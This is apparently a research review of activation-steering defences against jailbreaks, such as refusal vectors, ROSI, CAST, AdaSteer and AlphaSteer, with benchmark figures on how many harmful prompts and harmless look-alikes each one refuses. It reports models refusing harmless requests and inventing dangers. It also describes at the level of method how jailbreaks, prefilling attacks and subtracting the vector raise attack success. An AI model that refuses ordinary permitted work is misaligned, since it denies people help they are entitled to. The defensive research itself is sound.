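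Sheng and colleagues included this test to show how large the trade-off is, clearly not to find the best coefficient for a defender. A smaller coefficient would surely have given less extreme results in every column. The test shows that a fixed vector can stop all seven kinds of jailbreak if the operator ignores every other effect.

### Building the vector into the weights

*Steering Beyond the Support* includes a defence that falls between these extremes. The defence, called ROSI (for rank-one safety injection), uses a single vector to edit the model's weights permanently, so it acts on every input. It is close to always-on addition, but there is a difference. If the edit changes a weight matrix W to W + rwᵀ, where r is the refusal direction and w is another fixed vector, the output for an input x becomes

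(W + rwᵀ)x = Wx + (w·x)r

The edit always adds the same direction r, but the amount, w·x, varies with the input.

The researchers tested six jailbreaks on requests from HarmBench. They scored replies with StrongReject, which rates how specific and useful a harmful reply is instead of labelling it harmful or safe. They also measured how often the model refused borderline but safe questions from OR-Bench.

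| Model | Average StrongReject score | Refusal of borderline safe questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 14.9% to 6.0% | 7.4% to 31.4% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 59.7% to 8.5% | 1.7% to 35.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 33.3% to 7.8% | 4.6% to 31.8% |

The three models' scores were far apart before the edit and similar after it. Mistral improved the most because it had been by far the easiest to jailbreak. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by at most 5.6 points, so the edit left mathematical ability mostly intact. The drawback was that each edited model refused about a third of the borderline questions.

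StrongReject scores aren't directly comparable with the attack success rates in the other papers. If a model gave a vague, only partly useful answer to every harmful request, its StrongReject score might be 30%. Its attack success rate would be 0% under Shen and colleagues' rule that only a rating of 10 counts, but might be 100% under a classifier that flags any harmful content. Before-and-after comparisons within a paper are more trustworthy than comparisons between papers, but they can still mislead if the vector mostly turns detailed harmful answers into vague ones.

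### Reasoning models

Most of the models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier and answer without reasoning first. A chain of thought gives a jailbreak another way to succeed, because the model may reason its way to complying. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* tests steering on five reasoning models: Qwen3 1.7B and 8B, Phi-4-reasoning, Gemma 4 E4B and GPT-OSS-20B.

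The vector in this test doesn't come from a contrast between harmful and harmless prompts. The researchers first fine-tuned each model on pairs of prompts, each consisting of a plain harmful request and a jailbreak version of it. The training made the model's activations on the jailbreak match the original model's activations on the plain request, at the template tokens just before the reply. The steering vector is the average difference between the two models on the jailbreak prompts, scaled to length 1:

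d ∝ average of (h from the trained model − h from the original model)

If the training had succeeded perfectly, the trained model's activation on a jailbreak would equal the original model's activation on the plain request. Substituting this into the formula gives

d ∝ average of (h on the plain request − h on the jailbreak)

where both activations now come from the original model. This is the reverse of the shift that Yu and colleagues found jailbreaks cause. Adding the vector should therefore undo the jailbreak's effect on the activations. It is also close to Ball and colleagues' experiment, in which they subtracted a jailbreak vector from the activations.

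Adding the vector at later layers of the original Qwen3 8B changed little at a coefficient of 1. Refusals of jailbreak prompts rose steadily with the coefficient, and at 10 the model refused almost all of them. On harmless prompts, false refusals stayed near zero up to a coefficient of 5 and reached about 21% at 10. The operator of this model could therefore have partial protection with almost no false refusals, or nearly complete protection with a substantial number of them.

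Subtracting the vector from the fine-tuned model raised jailbreak success, and at a coefficient of 10 the model complied with most jailbreaks. The vector therefore seems to capture much of what the fine-tuning changed.

The effect was similar in Qwen3 1.7B, although the two Qwen models differed in how many harmless prompts they refused. The effect was only partial in the other three models, and the researchers found no coefficient that cleanly reversed the behaviour of both the original and the fine-tuned model. They suggest that tuning the settings for each model might produce better vectors. All these figures are refusal rates measured by phrase matching, not attack success rates.

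The researchers obtained the vector by fine-tuning a model to resist jailbreaks, which limits the method's practical value because anyone who has the vector already has that model. Fine-tuning Qwen3 8B reduced the success rate of a fixed set of jailbreaks from 62.6% to 0%, but the model's accuracy on a general knowledge test also fell from 80.3% to 75.0%. The approximation above suggests that an operator could skip the training and compute a similar vector from pairs of plain and jailbreak prompts, but the paper doesn't test this.

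Like most tests of fixed vectors, the steering test used jailbreaks that nobody had tuned against the defence. Such tests can greatly understate the danger. For example, a fixed set of jailbreaks succeeded against undefended GPT-OSS-20B 12% of the time, while an attacker model trained against GPT-OSS-20B succeeded 94% of the time.

GPT-OSS-20B is also one of the larger models in these studies. Only Shen and colleagues tested anything larger, up to 72 billion parameters. All six papers used open-weight models, so they provide no direct evidence about proprietary ones.

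## How many harmless requests are refused, and what else gets worse?

Models with a refusal vector added to every input have refused from about one in twenty harmless requests to nearly all of them. Much of this range comes from the strength of the vector, and much of the rest from the researchers' choice of harmless prompts. Strong vectors have also lowered models' scores on tests of general knowledge.

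### Refusing ordinary instructions

Arditi and colleagues added the full difference of means to each of their 13 models and gave each model 100 everyday instructions from Alpaca, such as describing two benefits of going to college. The models rarely refused these requests without the vector, but they refused them with it. Gemma 7B, which had declined to list the benefits of yoga, also declined to explain a machine learning algorithm in one sentence, on the grounds that people could use such algorithms maliciously. Its other refusals described a persuasive essay about lowering the voting age as unethical and a list of present continuous verbs as "illegal and unethical".

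These refusals are fluent and on topic, and in each one the model invents a danger that fits the request. That makes sense, because adding the vector with a coefficient of 1 moves the activations of harmless requests into the region where those of harmful requests normally lie.

The induce scores from the vector search estimate how likely each steered model is to refuse harmless prompts. They correspond to a probability of 75–88% for the six Qwen and Yi models and at least 94% for all the others except Llama 3 70B. These figures are only a rough guide because the scores are averages of log-odds, so one very strong refusal can offset several prompts that the model answers.

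*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* confirms that adding a refusal direction makes models refuse harmless instructions. This happened in every model tested, both with the difference of means and with directions found by gradient search, which caused slightly more refusals in most models. These refusals are a success for a researcher who wants to control refusal, but a defender wants the model to answer harmless requests.

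*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) computes separate directions for refusals based on lack of knowledge and on safety. Adding either one generally made models refuse prompts they would otherwise accept. The increase in refusals was large for Llama, moderate for Qwen and smaller for Gemma.

Lee and colleagues measured refusals of 450 harmful prompts from Sorry-Bench, a benchmark that covers 45 categories of harm, and 500 harmless instructions from Alpaca. They mainly studied conditional steering, but they also tested the plain vector on every prompt.

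| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8% to 100% | 0% to 96.4% |
| Danube 3 4B | 46.2% to 77.1% | 0.6% to 46.0% |
| OLMo 7B | 53.1% to 93.3% | 5.2% to 89.6% |
| Zephyr 7B | 35.8% to 99.3% | 0.2% to 94.8% |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19.3% to 98.0% | 1.0% to 91.8% |
| NeuralDaredevil 8B | 25.8% to 99.1% | 2.4% to 98.6% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7% to 84.4% | 3.0% to 80.6% |

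Adding the vector raised the average refusal rate across the seven models from 43.8% to 93.0% on harmful prompts and from 1.8% to 85.4% on harmless ones. The largest model, Qwen 1.5 32B, did worst. Without the vector, it refused 363 of the 450 harmful prompts and 15 of the 500 harmless ones. With the vector, it refused 17 more harmful prompts and 388 more harmless ones.

This is worse than the fixed trade-off curve predicts. In the six models where the formula gives a value, the gap between harmful and harmless prompts was 1.3 to 2.8 standard deviations without the vector and less than 0.9 with it. The vector made the models more cautious and also less able to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

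A defender could probably do better than these figures. Lee and colleagues chose the strength by hand for a method that adds the vector only when a prompt looks harmful, so they had little reason to keep it low. They also computed the vector from refusals of Alpaca instructions, so it may be especially effective at causing refusals of similar instructions. Danube refused the fewest harmless prompts but also the fewest harmful ones, as we would expect if the vector had a weaker effect on it.

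The test had no jailbreaks either, so the middle column measures refusals of plain harmful requests. On the same prompts, Llama 2 13B Chat with no vector refused 88.4% of the harmful ones and 3.0% of the harmless ones. Ordinary safety training evidently gave that model a much better balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones than the vector gave the others.

### A test built from harmless look-alikes

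Alpaca instructions are easy to tell apart from harmful requests. *PatchBench* is a harder test because it includes harmless prompts that resemble each harmful request. It also starts from harmful requests that the model has answered, since a defence has nothing to fix when the model already refuses.

The researchers began with 27,870 prompts from 37 public jailbreak datasets. They removed duplicates, malformed prompts and prompts with only weak harmful intent, which left 15,314. They gave these to eight open-weight models from four developers and collected 122,512 replies. WildGuard, a classifier that labels whether a reply is harmful and whether it refuses, identified 6,380 of the replies as harmful answers.

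A language model then compared pairs of these cases and chose the more harmful one, with at least 50 comparisons per case. The researchers used the results to rank the cases with Elo, the chess rating system. They read the top 200 cases for each model and kept the 50 worst from each, 400 in total. Of these, 38.5% concern weapons, 36.0% cyberattacks, and the rest crime, fraud and abuse.

The prompts come from jailbreak datasets, but some are not disguised. The paper's two examples are direct requests, one about making chemical weapons without controlled ingredients and the other about silencing a pistol. This test therefore focuses less on clever attacks than the tests in the previous section, and more on harmful requests that happen to get past a particular model.

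For each case, Mistral Large, a language model, wrote 29 more prompts:

- 19 harmful variants, made up of 10 paraphrases, translations into French and Spanish, 3 versions with different punctuation, 1 with inverted capitals, and 3 with spelling or grammatical changes
- 5 harmless prompts with the same structure as the original
- 5 harmless prompts that reuse its dangerous words

In an invented example, a request for instructions on picking a neighbour's lock might lead to two harmless prompts: "How do I change the battery in my neighbour's doorbell?", which keeps the structure of the request, and "When did people first use lock picks?", which keeps its words.

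Including the original, each case has 20 harmful and 10 harmless prompts, for a total of 1,000 harmful and 500 harmless prompts per model. The researchers read about 50 of these sets before settling on the instructions for Mistral Large.

Mistral Large had to keep the answer choices unchanged when it wrote structural look-alikes of multiple-choice questions, which may have created some odd prompts. A harmless question could come with answer choices about weapons, making a refusal easier to excuse. This probably didn't matter much without steering, because the models refused only 1.6% of all the look-alikes, but it might have mattered more once the vector had made them cautious.

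#### Checking the judge

WildGuard also scored the replies in the main test. To check its accuracy, three people labelled 202 replies as refusals or not, and WildGuard agreed with their majority vote 92.6% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.84, within the range for pairs of the human labellers (0.80 to 0.94).

WildGuard missed 11 of the 78 replies that people considered refusals and wrongly flagged 4 of the other 124 as refusals. This suggests that the true rate of over-refusal is somewhat higher than the reported one.

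This bias, which the paper describes as slight and uniform across methods, can't be uniform across all prompts. If WildGuard missed 14% of refusals everywhere, it could hardly label more than 86% of any set of replies as refusals, but it labelled 95.6% of one steered model's replies to harmful prompts as refusals. It is therefore hard to say how much to correct the figures for harmless prompts.

### Results on the look-alikes

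*PatchBench* calls always-on addition "AST", for activation steering. It tests AST with a refusal vector computed the same way as Lee and colleagues' and added in the middle half of the layers.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless look-alikes answered | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 40.1% to 95.6% | 98.6% to 66.8% | 66.5% to 45.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 32.2% to 89.9% | 99.2% to 63.2% | 62.0% to 40.4% |
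| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2% to 88.4% | 97.1% to 47.8% | 68.3% to 62.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% to 87.1% | 98.8% to 28.4% | 58.4% to 41.2% |
| Average | 30.4% to 90.2% | 98.4% to 51.5% | 63.8% to 47.3% |

With the vector added, the models refused about 60 percentage points more of the harmful prompts and answered about 47 points fewer of the harmless look-alikes. Gemma had answered almost all of the look-alikes before, but now answered little more than a quarter. The models, especially Gemma and Llama, answered fewer of both the look-alikes with dangerous words and those structured like harmful prompts, so teaching the model to ignore alarming words would not have solved the problem.

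The vector still improved the balance in one sense, because it widened the gap between refusal rates on harmful prompts and on look-alikes from 28.8 points to 41.7. The gap widened in every model except Gemma. In Lee and colleagues' test it narrowed from 42.0 points to 7.6, most likely because of the vector strength they used, even though their harmless prompts were much easier to recognise.

The researchers built the test from requests that each model had answered, yet the models refused 30.4% of the harmful prompts without steering. Most of these refusals must have come from the variants, so a small change in wording was often enough to bring a refusal back. Some of the failures were therefore already close to being refused, and a vector may stop them more easily than a jailbreak designed to keep working.

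#### How reliable the figures are

The researchers repeated the test with look-alikes and harmful variants written by GPT-4o. With always-on addition, the four models refused 88.1% of the harmful prompts on average and answered 52.8% of the look-alikes. Both figures are within about two points of the original results, so the outcome doesn't seem to depend on how Mistral Large wrote the original prompts.

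The scores have no error bars because greedy decoding gives the same replies every time, so they are exact for this set of prompts. But we mostly want to know how a model would treat other prompts, and each model's 500 look-alikes come from just 50 harmful requests. If the look-alikes were independent, the standard error of a score near 50% would be about 2 points. If all ten from the same request always got the same treatment, it would be about 7 points. Even then, the smallest fall in the table, Qwen's 32 points, would be far too large to be due to chance.

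The strength is a bigger source of doubt because, as explained earlier, the researchers probably set it higher than a defender would.

#### The exception

The researchers also tested Llama 4 Scout, a 109-billion-parameter model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. With always-on addition, it refused 62.5% of harmful prompts, up from 18.0%, and still answered 94.5% of harmless look-alikes, down from 98.6%.

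This is much better than lowering the refusal threshold would have achieved. On the fixed curve, a threshold that refused 5.5% of look-alikes would have refused about 38% of harmful prompts. The vector therefore acted on something that distinguishes the two kinds of prompt in this model, at least at this strength.

*PatchBench* presents the Scout experiment as evidence that the trade-off between stopping harm and preserving harmless answers extends to larger models. That is true of one of the conditional methods it tested, but harder to say of the always-on vector. Scout answered more than a third of the harmful prompts even with the vector, so steering it more strongly might have reduced its harmless answers as much as the smaller models'. Or large models may separate harmful requests from look-alikes more cleanly. One model isn't enough to decide between these explanations, particularly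 one with such an unusual design, and Lee and colleagues' largest model did badly.

### General knowledge

MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in subjects from law to physics. Its questions are harmless, and few resemble jailbreaks. Adding the refusal vector to every input lowered accuracy on MMLU by 6.2 points in Llama 3.1 8B, 17.2 in Gemma 3 4B, 20.8 in Qwen 2.5 3B and 21.6 in Mistral 7B.

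The losses are more serious than they look, because guessing on these four-choice questions would score 25%. Mistral fell from 37 points above guessing to 15 points above. Qwen and Gemma also lost about half of their margin over guessing, while Llama lost about a seventh.

Qwen and Mistral refused fewer harmless look-alikes than the other two models, but their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell the most. Some of their replies to look-alikes were probably poor or meaningless without being refusals. *PatchBench* would still count such replies as answers, so its figures for these two models may understate the damage. In Sheng and colleagues' test, described in the previous section, Qwen 2.5 7B also answered most of the safe questions but solved almost no maths problems.

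A related experiment by Arditi and colleagues suggests how a strong vector could damage answers. They measured cross-entropy loss, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well, on each model's own replies to harmless instructions. Subtracting the refusal vector roughly doubled the loss or raised it further in all 13 models. In Llama 3 8B, for instance, the loss rose from 0.195 to 0.441, but only to 0.213 when they erased the direction instead. Their explanation is that harmless activations are already low along the refusal direction, so subtracting the vector pushes them far outside their usual range.

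Conversely, adding more than the difference of means moves harmless activations past the range of harmful ones, into a region where the model's later layers have had little training. Harmful prompts start further along the vector's direction, so a smaller addition takes them there. This is inferred by analogy with the subtraction experiment, not measured directly, but it is consistent with the fluent refusals at a coefficient of 1 and the loss of knowledge at stronger settings.

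### Why other papers report small costs

A fixed vector stopped many jailbreaks in both *Always Refuse* and *Jailbreak Antidote*, with almost no apparent side effects. In *Always Refuse*, refusals of harmless prompts rose by under two points, and in *Jailbreak Antidote*, most models replied to ordinary instructions as well as before. These results don't necessarily contradict *PatchBench*, because the papers measured different things.

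As explained earlier, adding the vector at moderate strength should make a model refuse far fewer ordinary requests than harmless ones that look harmful, so a paper that tests only ordinary requests may find almost no increase in refusals. But when Lee and colleagues used a strong vector, the models refused most of their ordinary harmless prompts too.

**Win rates instead of refusal rates.** A win rate mixes refusals with everything else that affects the quality of a reply. Suppose a judge always prefers an answer to a refusal and otherwise finds the two models equally good. If the steered model refuses a share q of the prompts, its win rate is

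W = 50% × (1 − q)

Refusing one harmless request in twenty would lower the win rate only from 50% to 47.5%, close to the 47.4% that *Jailbreak Antidote* reports for Gemma 2 9B. Users would notice that many refusals, but a 2.5-point drop in win rate is easy to dismiss as noise.

MMLU, a knowledge test, can reveal broad damage to a model, but it can miss an increase in refusals because it contains few questions that a cautious model would mistake for attacks. Llama 3.1 8B lost only 6.2 points on MMLU, while the share of harmless requests resembling attacks that it answered fell by 49.3 points. One of the conditional methods in *PatchBench* lowered the same model's score by 0.07 points on MMLU and 26.3 points on these look-alikes.

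*What Drives Representation Steering?* and Arditi and colleagues detect refusals of harmless prompts by searching replies for stock phrases, which can miss evasive replies. One of the Gemma refusals above ended by recommending that the user look for a different source. If the model had written only that sentence, it would have matched none of the 12 phrases on Arditi and colleagues' list, and the reply would have counted as an answer. Phrase matching can also count a good answer as a refusal, since a letter of complaint might contain "I cannot".

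Replacing the phrase list with a safety classifier such as Llama Guard wouldn't help with harmless prompts, because the classifier would label refusals as safe, just like helpful answers. The judge has to detect refusals, as WildGuard does.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts is widest at intermediate strengths and closes as the vector gets stronger. Two studies of the same vector on the same model could therefore reach opposite conclusions about its selectivity if they used different strengths.

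Strength settings also don't carry over between vectors. In the same experiment, directions computed from safety and content-policy refusals made refusals rise steeply, until nearly every request was refused at fairly low strengths. Directions computed from incomplete requests, or from requests beyond the model's abilities, needed higher strengths to have the same effect.

Small samples, such as the 210 harmless prompts in *Always Refuse*, make it difficult to rule out a refusal rate that would matter in practice. If a steered model refuses none of 100 harmless prompts, its true refusal rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. For a service that handles a million harmless requests a day, that would be 30,000 refusals.

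Differences in measurement don't explain all of the disagreement. The researchers who report small side effects also blocked fewer attacks. With the vector in *Always Refuse*, 31.3% of attacks still succeeded, whereas the four smaller models in *PatchBench* answered only about 10% of harmful prompts. The side effects seem to be small when protection is partial, and large when a plain vector gives close to complete protection.

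### From percentages to requests

The number of people affected depends on how many harmful and harmless requests a model receives. Suppose that it receives 10 harmful prompts and 100 harmless look-alikes, and that the average rates from *PatchBench* apply. The extra refusals are

harmful: 10 × (0.902 − 0.304) ≈ 6

harmless: 100 × (0.984 − 0.515) ≈ 47

The model refuses about 6 more harmful prompts and about 47 more harmless ones, or nearly 8 extra harmless refusals for each extra harmful one. Using the rates for Gemma 3 4B, it refuses about 7 more harmful prompts and 70 more harmless ones. Using those for Llama 4 Scout, it refuses about 4 more of each.

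The number of harmless requests refused for each extra harmful one depends heavily on the mix of requests. With equal numbers of harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes, the model would refuse more additional harmful prompts than harmless ones. With 1,000 look-alikes for every 10 harmful prompts, it would refuse about 78 harmless requests for each extra harmful one.

Ordinary traffic would look different, mainly because most requests to a chatbot don't resemble attacks. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful, 100 are look-alikes (harmless requests that resemble attacks) and 9,890 are ordinary. These shares are invented, and a tool for security engineers would receive far more look-alikes than a recipe app. The result then depends on how many ordinary requests the vector makes the model refuse.

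| Extra refusals of ordinary requests | Extra harmless requests refused in total |
|---|---|
| 0% | 47 |
| 0.1% | 57 |
| 1% | 146 |
| 83.6%, the average in Lee and colleagues' test | about 8,300 |

If the vector never affects ordinary requests, all the added refusals come from look-alikes. But ordinary requests are so numerous that refusing even 1% more of them adds about 99 refusals, twice as many as the look-alikes add. An operator therefore needs to test on look-alikes, to find where the model first goes wrong, and on a large sample of ordinary requests, to detect a small rise in refusals that would affect many people.

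The benefit would also be different in ordinary traffic. *PatchBench* starts from harmful requests that the model had answered, which leaves a lot of room for improvement. If the model already refused 9 of the 10 harmful requests in the example, the vector could stop at most one more, while still refusing just as many harmless requests. However, determined attackers keep trying until something works rather than sending a random sample of requests, and most of their successful attempts would be among the prompts that the model fails to refuse.

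## What reduces the over-refusal, and at what price?

Researchers have tried three ways to reduce the over-refusal: adding the vector to fewer entries of the activation, training the model to tolerate it, and adding it only, or more strongly, to suspicious prompts. The third has worked best. In the main comparison, models using two methods of this kind refused nearly as many harmful prompts as models with always-on addition, and far fewer harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. These methods need more data and tuning than a fixed vector, and some models still refuse many harmless requests with them.

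### Changing fewer numbers

The smallest change is to keep adding the vector to every input but to leave most of its entries out. Shen and colleagues do this with a mask m:

mᵢ = 1 if |dᵢ| ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise

h′ = h + α(d ⊙ m)

Here d is their safety direction, a vector of length 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. They set the cut-off τ to keep a chosen share k of the entries. Their usual setting of 5% keeps about 205 of the 4,096 entries in a model such as Llama 3.1 8B. They reason that a few large entries carry most of the safety information, so leaving the rest alone should do less damage to the model's other abilities.

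Two of the paper's claims about the mask seem to conflict. One is that changing 5% of the entries gives nearly the same results as changing all of them. The other is that the win rate on ordinary instructions "drops sharply" when all of them are changed (k = 100%).

Both can be true because the mask also shortens the vector. For example, the direction (0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1) has length 1. Keeping only its largest entry gives (0.8, 0, 0, 0, 0), which has length 0.8 and, with the same α, moves the activation only 0.64 times as far along the original direction. If the 4,096 entries of a real direction followed a bell curve, the largest 5% would produce only 28% of the full movement. The paper describes the distribution as long-tailed, so the true share is probably higher, but the masked vector is still weaker at any given α.

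The sharp drop comes from a comparison at equal values of α, where the full vector has a stronger effect. The near-identical results come from a plot of win rate against the share of attacks blocked for Llama 3.1 8B, which allows a comparison at equal protection. Most likely, the mask gives about the same trade-off in that model but needs a larger α to block the same share of attacks.

Shen and colleagues also report that keeping 1% or 5% of the vector's entries gives a better balance across several models, while keeping 0.5% hardly improves safety. However, they list only one range of α for each model. If they used that range for every percentage, the 0.5% vector may have failed only because it was too weak. The same problem affects their finding that the largest entries usually work better than randomly chosen ones, since a random 5% of the entries would produce only about 5% of the full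 vector's movement.

The sweep over α shows the over-refusal clearly. Shen and colleagues give one model three requests: to write a racist letter to a colleague about their marriage, to explain how people wrote such letters in the past, and to write a letter celebrating the marriage.

| α | Racist letter | Past-tense version | Celebratory letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Refused | Answered | Written |
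| 0.14 | Refused | Answered | Written |
| 0.28 | Refused | Refused | Written |
| 0.51 | Refused | Refused | Refused |

At 0.28 the vector works as intended, but at 0.51 it also blocks the kind letter. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern on AlpacaEval, where increasing α in Llama 3 8B and 70B raised refusals and lowered the win rate.

The mask cannot change this pattern much, because the masked vector is still the same for every prompt and so gives the model no new information about which requests are harmful. It may reduce damage to unrelated abilities. At the chosen strength, Llama 3 8B scored 67.4% on MMLU, against 66.7% without the vector.

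### Training the model to tolerate the vector

A model's later layers have had no training on activations with a refusal vector added. Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, therefore trained a model to behave normally on harmless requests while the vector is present. They call the method KL-then-steer. It minimises

average over x and v of KL(trained model with v added, on x ‖ original model without v, on x)

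where x is a harmless request and v is a steering vector. As before, KL measures the difference in next-token probabilities, so the training penalises any change that the vector makes to a harmless answer.

The researchers trained Llama 2 7B Chat on 200,000 examples from UltraChat, a set of general conversations. For each batch, they built a new vector by contrasting sentences about a bad concept, such as crime, with sentences about a neutral one, such as tennis. They multiplied the vector by a random strength, positive or negative, and added it while the model processed the batch. They left out the vector on 12.5% of batches, which helped the model keep its normal abilities.

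Stickland and colleagues found that refusal vectors still affected the model's responses to jailbreak prompts after this training. They attribute this to jailbreaks being unlike the UltraChat requests. The method therefore relies on the difference between ordinary requests and attacks, much as a gate would. The model might treat a harmless question about explosives like either one, but the researchers did not test such questions.

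After training, they steered the model by adding the difference between its mean activations on safe and unsafe replies at every token in layers 2 to 22. They tested ten jailbreak formats and a prefilling attack, in which the attacker writes the start of a harmful answer and lets the model continue. They measured general ability with MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions for which GPT-4 scores the model's answers out of 10.

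| Model | Size of multiplier | Jailbreak success | Prefilling success | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 20.3% | 92% | 6.53 |
| Original | 0.5 | 19.3% | 86% | 6.05 |
| Original | 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 4.67 |
| After KL-then-steer | 0.5 | 17.7% | 88% | 6.43 |
| After KL-then-steer | 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 5.17 |
| Ordinary safety fine-tuning | 0 | 14.3% | 78% | 6.43 |
| Cautious system prompt | 0 | 11.6% | 90% | 3.54 |

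KL-then-steer training recovered most of the lost ability at a multiplier of 0.5, but only about a quarter of it at 0.75. The protection was small in both cases. Ordinary safety fine-tuning, with no vector, gave the same MT-Bench score as the trained model at 0.5 and a lower jailbreak success rate. The fine-tuning took about 50 minutes on one GPU, compared with 12 hours for KL-then-steer.

The researchers' headline result is that their best method, KL-then-steer combined with safety fine-tuning, prevents 44% of jailbreaks with almost no loss of helpfulness. In their main table, though, the combination reduces jailbreak success from 20.3% to 13.5%, a cut of about a third. They acknowledge that they could not reduce jailbreaks to "near-zero levels" and describe steering as a useful addition to fine-tuning, not a replacement for it.

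The jailbreak judge's instructions also treated nonsensical output as acceptable. The original model's MT-Bench score fell by almost two points at 0.75, so some of the improvement there could come from damaged text. As with win rates, a model can get a good MT-Bench score and still refuse harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

KL-then-steer keeps some of the flexibility of steering, since an operator could train the model once and change vectors later. The same trained model also tolerated a vector that discourages agreeing with the user's mistaken suggestions, although the researchers had not trained it for that purpose. But the training modifies the model's weights, which steering was supposed to avoid.

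### Adding the vector only when a prompt looks harmful

Lee and colleagues leave the model's weights alone and use a gate. Their method, CAST (conditional activation steering), uses a second vector c, the condition vector, which they compute by contrasting harmful with harmless prompts. It compares the activation h at an early layer with its projection onto c:

s = cos(h, proj_c h) = |c·h| / (‖c‖ ‖h‖)

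The score s is the absolute value of the cosine similarity between the activation and the condition vector. In practice, the method also applies a squashing function to the projection, so its scores follow this formula only approximately. If s passes a threshold θ, the model adds the refusal vector at later layers for the rest of the reply. Otherwise it runs unchanged.

The check happens once, while the model reads the prompt, and adds almost no computation. Harmful prompts can score above or below the threshold. In Hermes 2 Pro, for example, the method adds the refusal vector when the score at layer 7 is below 0.048.

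Lee and colleagues choose the layer, the threshold and the direction of the comparison by a grid search that maximises the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful prompts that the gate flags. Precision depends on the mix of prompts, so a threshold chosen on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts will probably be too loose for a service where nearly all requests are harmless.

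In Lee and colleagues' own test, the gate removed nearly all the over-refusal. Averaged across the seven models, it lowered the refusal rate on ordinary Alpaca instructions from 85.4% to 3.6%, while the rate on harmful prompts fell only from 93.0% to 84.0%.

Qwen 1.5 32B even refused slightly more harmful prompts with the gate (86.7%) than without it (84.4%). The gate only withholds the vector, so the vector must have turned some of this model's own refusals into replies that the judge counted as answers.

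### Varying the strength

AdaSteer replaces the on-off switch with a coefficient that changes from prompt to prompt. It measures how far the prompt's activation lies along a rejection direction, computed from refused and answered harmful prompts, and sets the coefficient with a straight-line formula:

λ = w × position + b

The values of w and b are fitted to the almost linear relationship, described earlier, between a prompt's position and the strength needed to make the model refuse it. A second formula, based on a harmfulness direction, sets the strength of a counteracting vector, which is fitted on harmless prompts that the refusal vector made the model refuse. In *PatchBench*'s version, the refusal vector acts from the middle layers and the counteracting vector acts in the last quarter of the model. Upper and lower limits on both coefficients prevent extreme values from wrecking the text.

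AlphaSteer, from Sheng and colleagues, tries to make the added term vanish on harmless prompts. It first collects activations on many harmless prompts and finds the directions in which they hardly vary from zero. A matrix P keeps only the part of an activation that lies in those directions, so Ph is close to zero for a typical harmless prompt. The method then fits a second matrix so that, for harmful prompts, multiplying Ph by it gives roughly the refusal vector r. Because the target is the same r for every harmful prompt, the fitted term simplifies to

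h′ = h + λ(w·h)r

for some fixed vector w. As in ROSI's weight edit, only the strength of the push depends on the prompt.

Suppose activations had two entries, and ordinary harmless prompts varied only in the first, with the second at 0. Let w = (0, 0.25). A harmful prompt with activation (3, 4) has a score w·h of 1 and receives the full refusal vector, while an ordinary harmless prompt has a score of 0 and receives none of it. But a harmless prompt that resembles a harmful one, with activation (3, 2), has a score of 0.5 and receives half of the vector. The added term is zero only for harmless prompts that resemble those used to compute P.

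### Results on look-alikes

*PatchBench* tested all three methods on its harmful prompts and their harmless look-alikes. CAST gives the cleanest comparison with always-on addition because it used the same refusal vector and coefficient, so only the gate differed. Each cell gives the share of harmful prompts refused, followed by the share of look-alikes answered. With the vector always on, the four smaller models refused an average of 90.2% of harmful prompts and answered 51.5% of look-alikes.

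| Model | CAST | AdaSteer | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 82.5%, 82.4% | 87.9%, 84.4% | 92.5%, 94.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 67.5%, 91.4% | 77.2%, 96.0% | 73.2%, 95.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.5%, 70.8% | 88.5%, 65.3% | 87.7%, 73.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.5%, 76.8% | 87.6%, 86.7% | 65.8%, 94.8% |
| Average of the four | 72.5%, 80.3% | 85.3%, 83.1% | 79.8%, 89.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 44.6%, 94.6% | 73.6%, 84.2% | 79.7%, 74.8% |

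The best individual results came from AdaSteer on Gemma and AlphaSteer on Qwen. AdaSteer refused as many harmful prompts as the always-on vector, and its answer rate on look-alikes was 58 points higher. AlphaSteer's refusal rate on harmful prompts was 3 points lower than the always-on vector's, and its answer rate on look-alikes was 27 points higher.

Llama 3.1 8B was the hardest of the smaller models. All three methods made it refuse more than 80% of its harmful prompts, but also between 26% and 35% of the look-alikes, compared with 3% without steering. AlphaSteer mostly blocked look-alikes that had the same structure as a harmful request, while AdaSteer also blocked many that shared its dangerous words. Cyberattacks make up 58% of Llama's original harmful cases, so many of its look-alikes are probably ordinary technical questions, which may be harder to tell apart from the attacks.

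On Gemma and Mistral, the main drawback was missed harmful prompts. CAST caught only 58.5% of them on Gemma, nearly 29 percentage points fewer than the always-on vector, and AlphaSteer did only a little better.

The gap d from the fixed trade-off curve allows a rough comparison of methods that refuse different amounts. Calculated from these figures and averaged over the four smaller models, d was 1.7 standard deviations with no steering, 1.4 with the vector always on, 1.5 with CAST, 2.1 with AdaSteer and 2.3 with AlphaSteer. CAST answered more look-alikes than the always-on vector mainly because it refused less of everything. AdaSteer and AlphaSteer separated harmful prompts from look-alikes better than the unsteered models.

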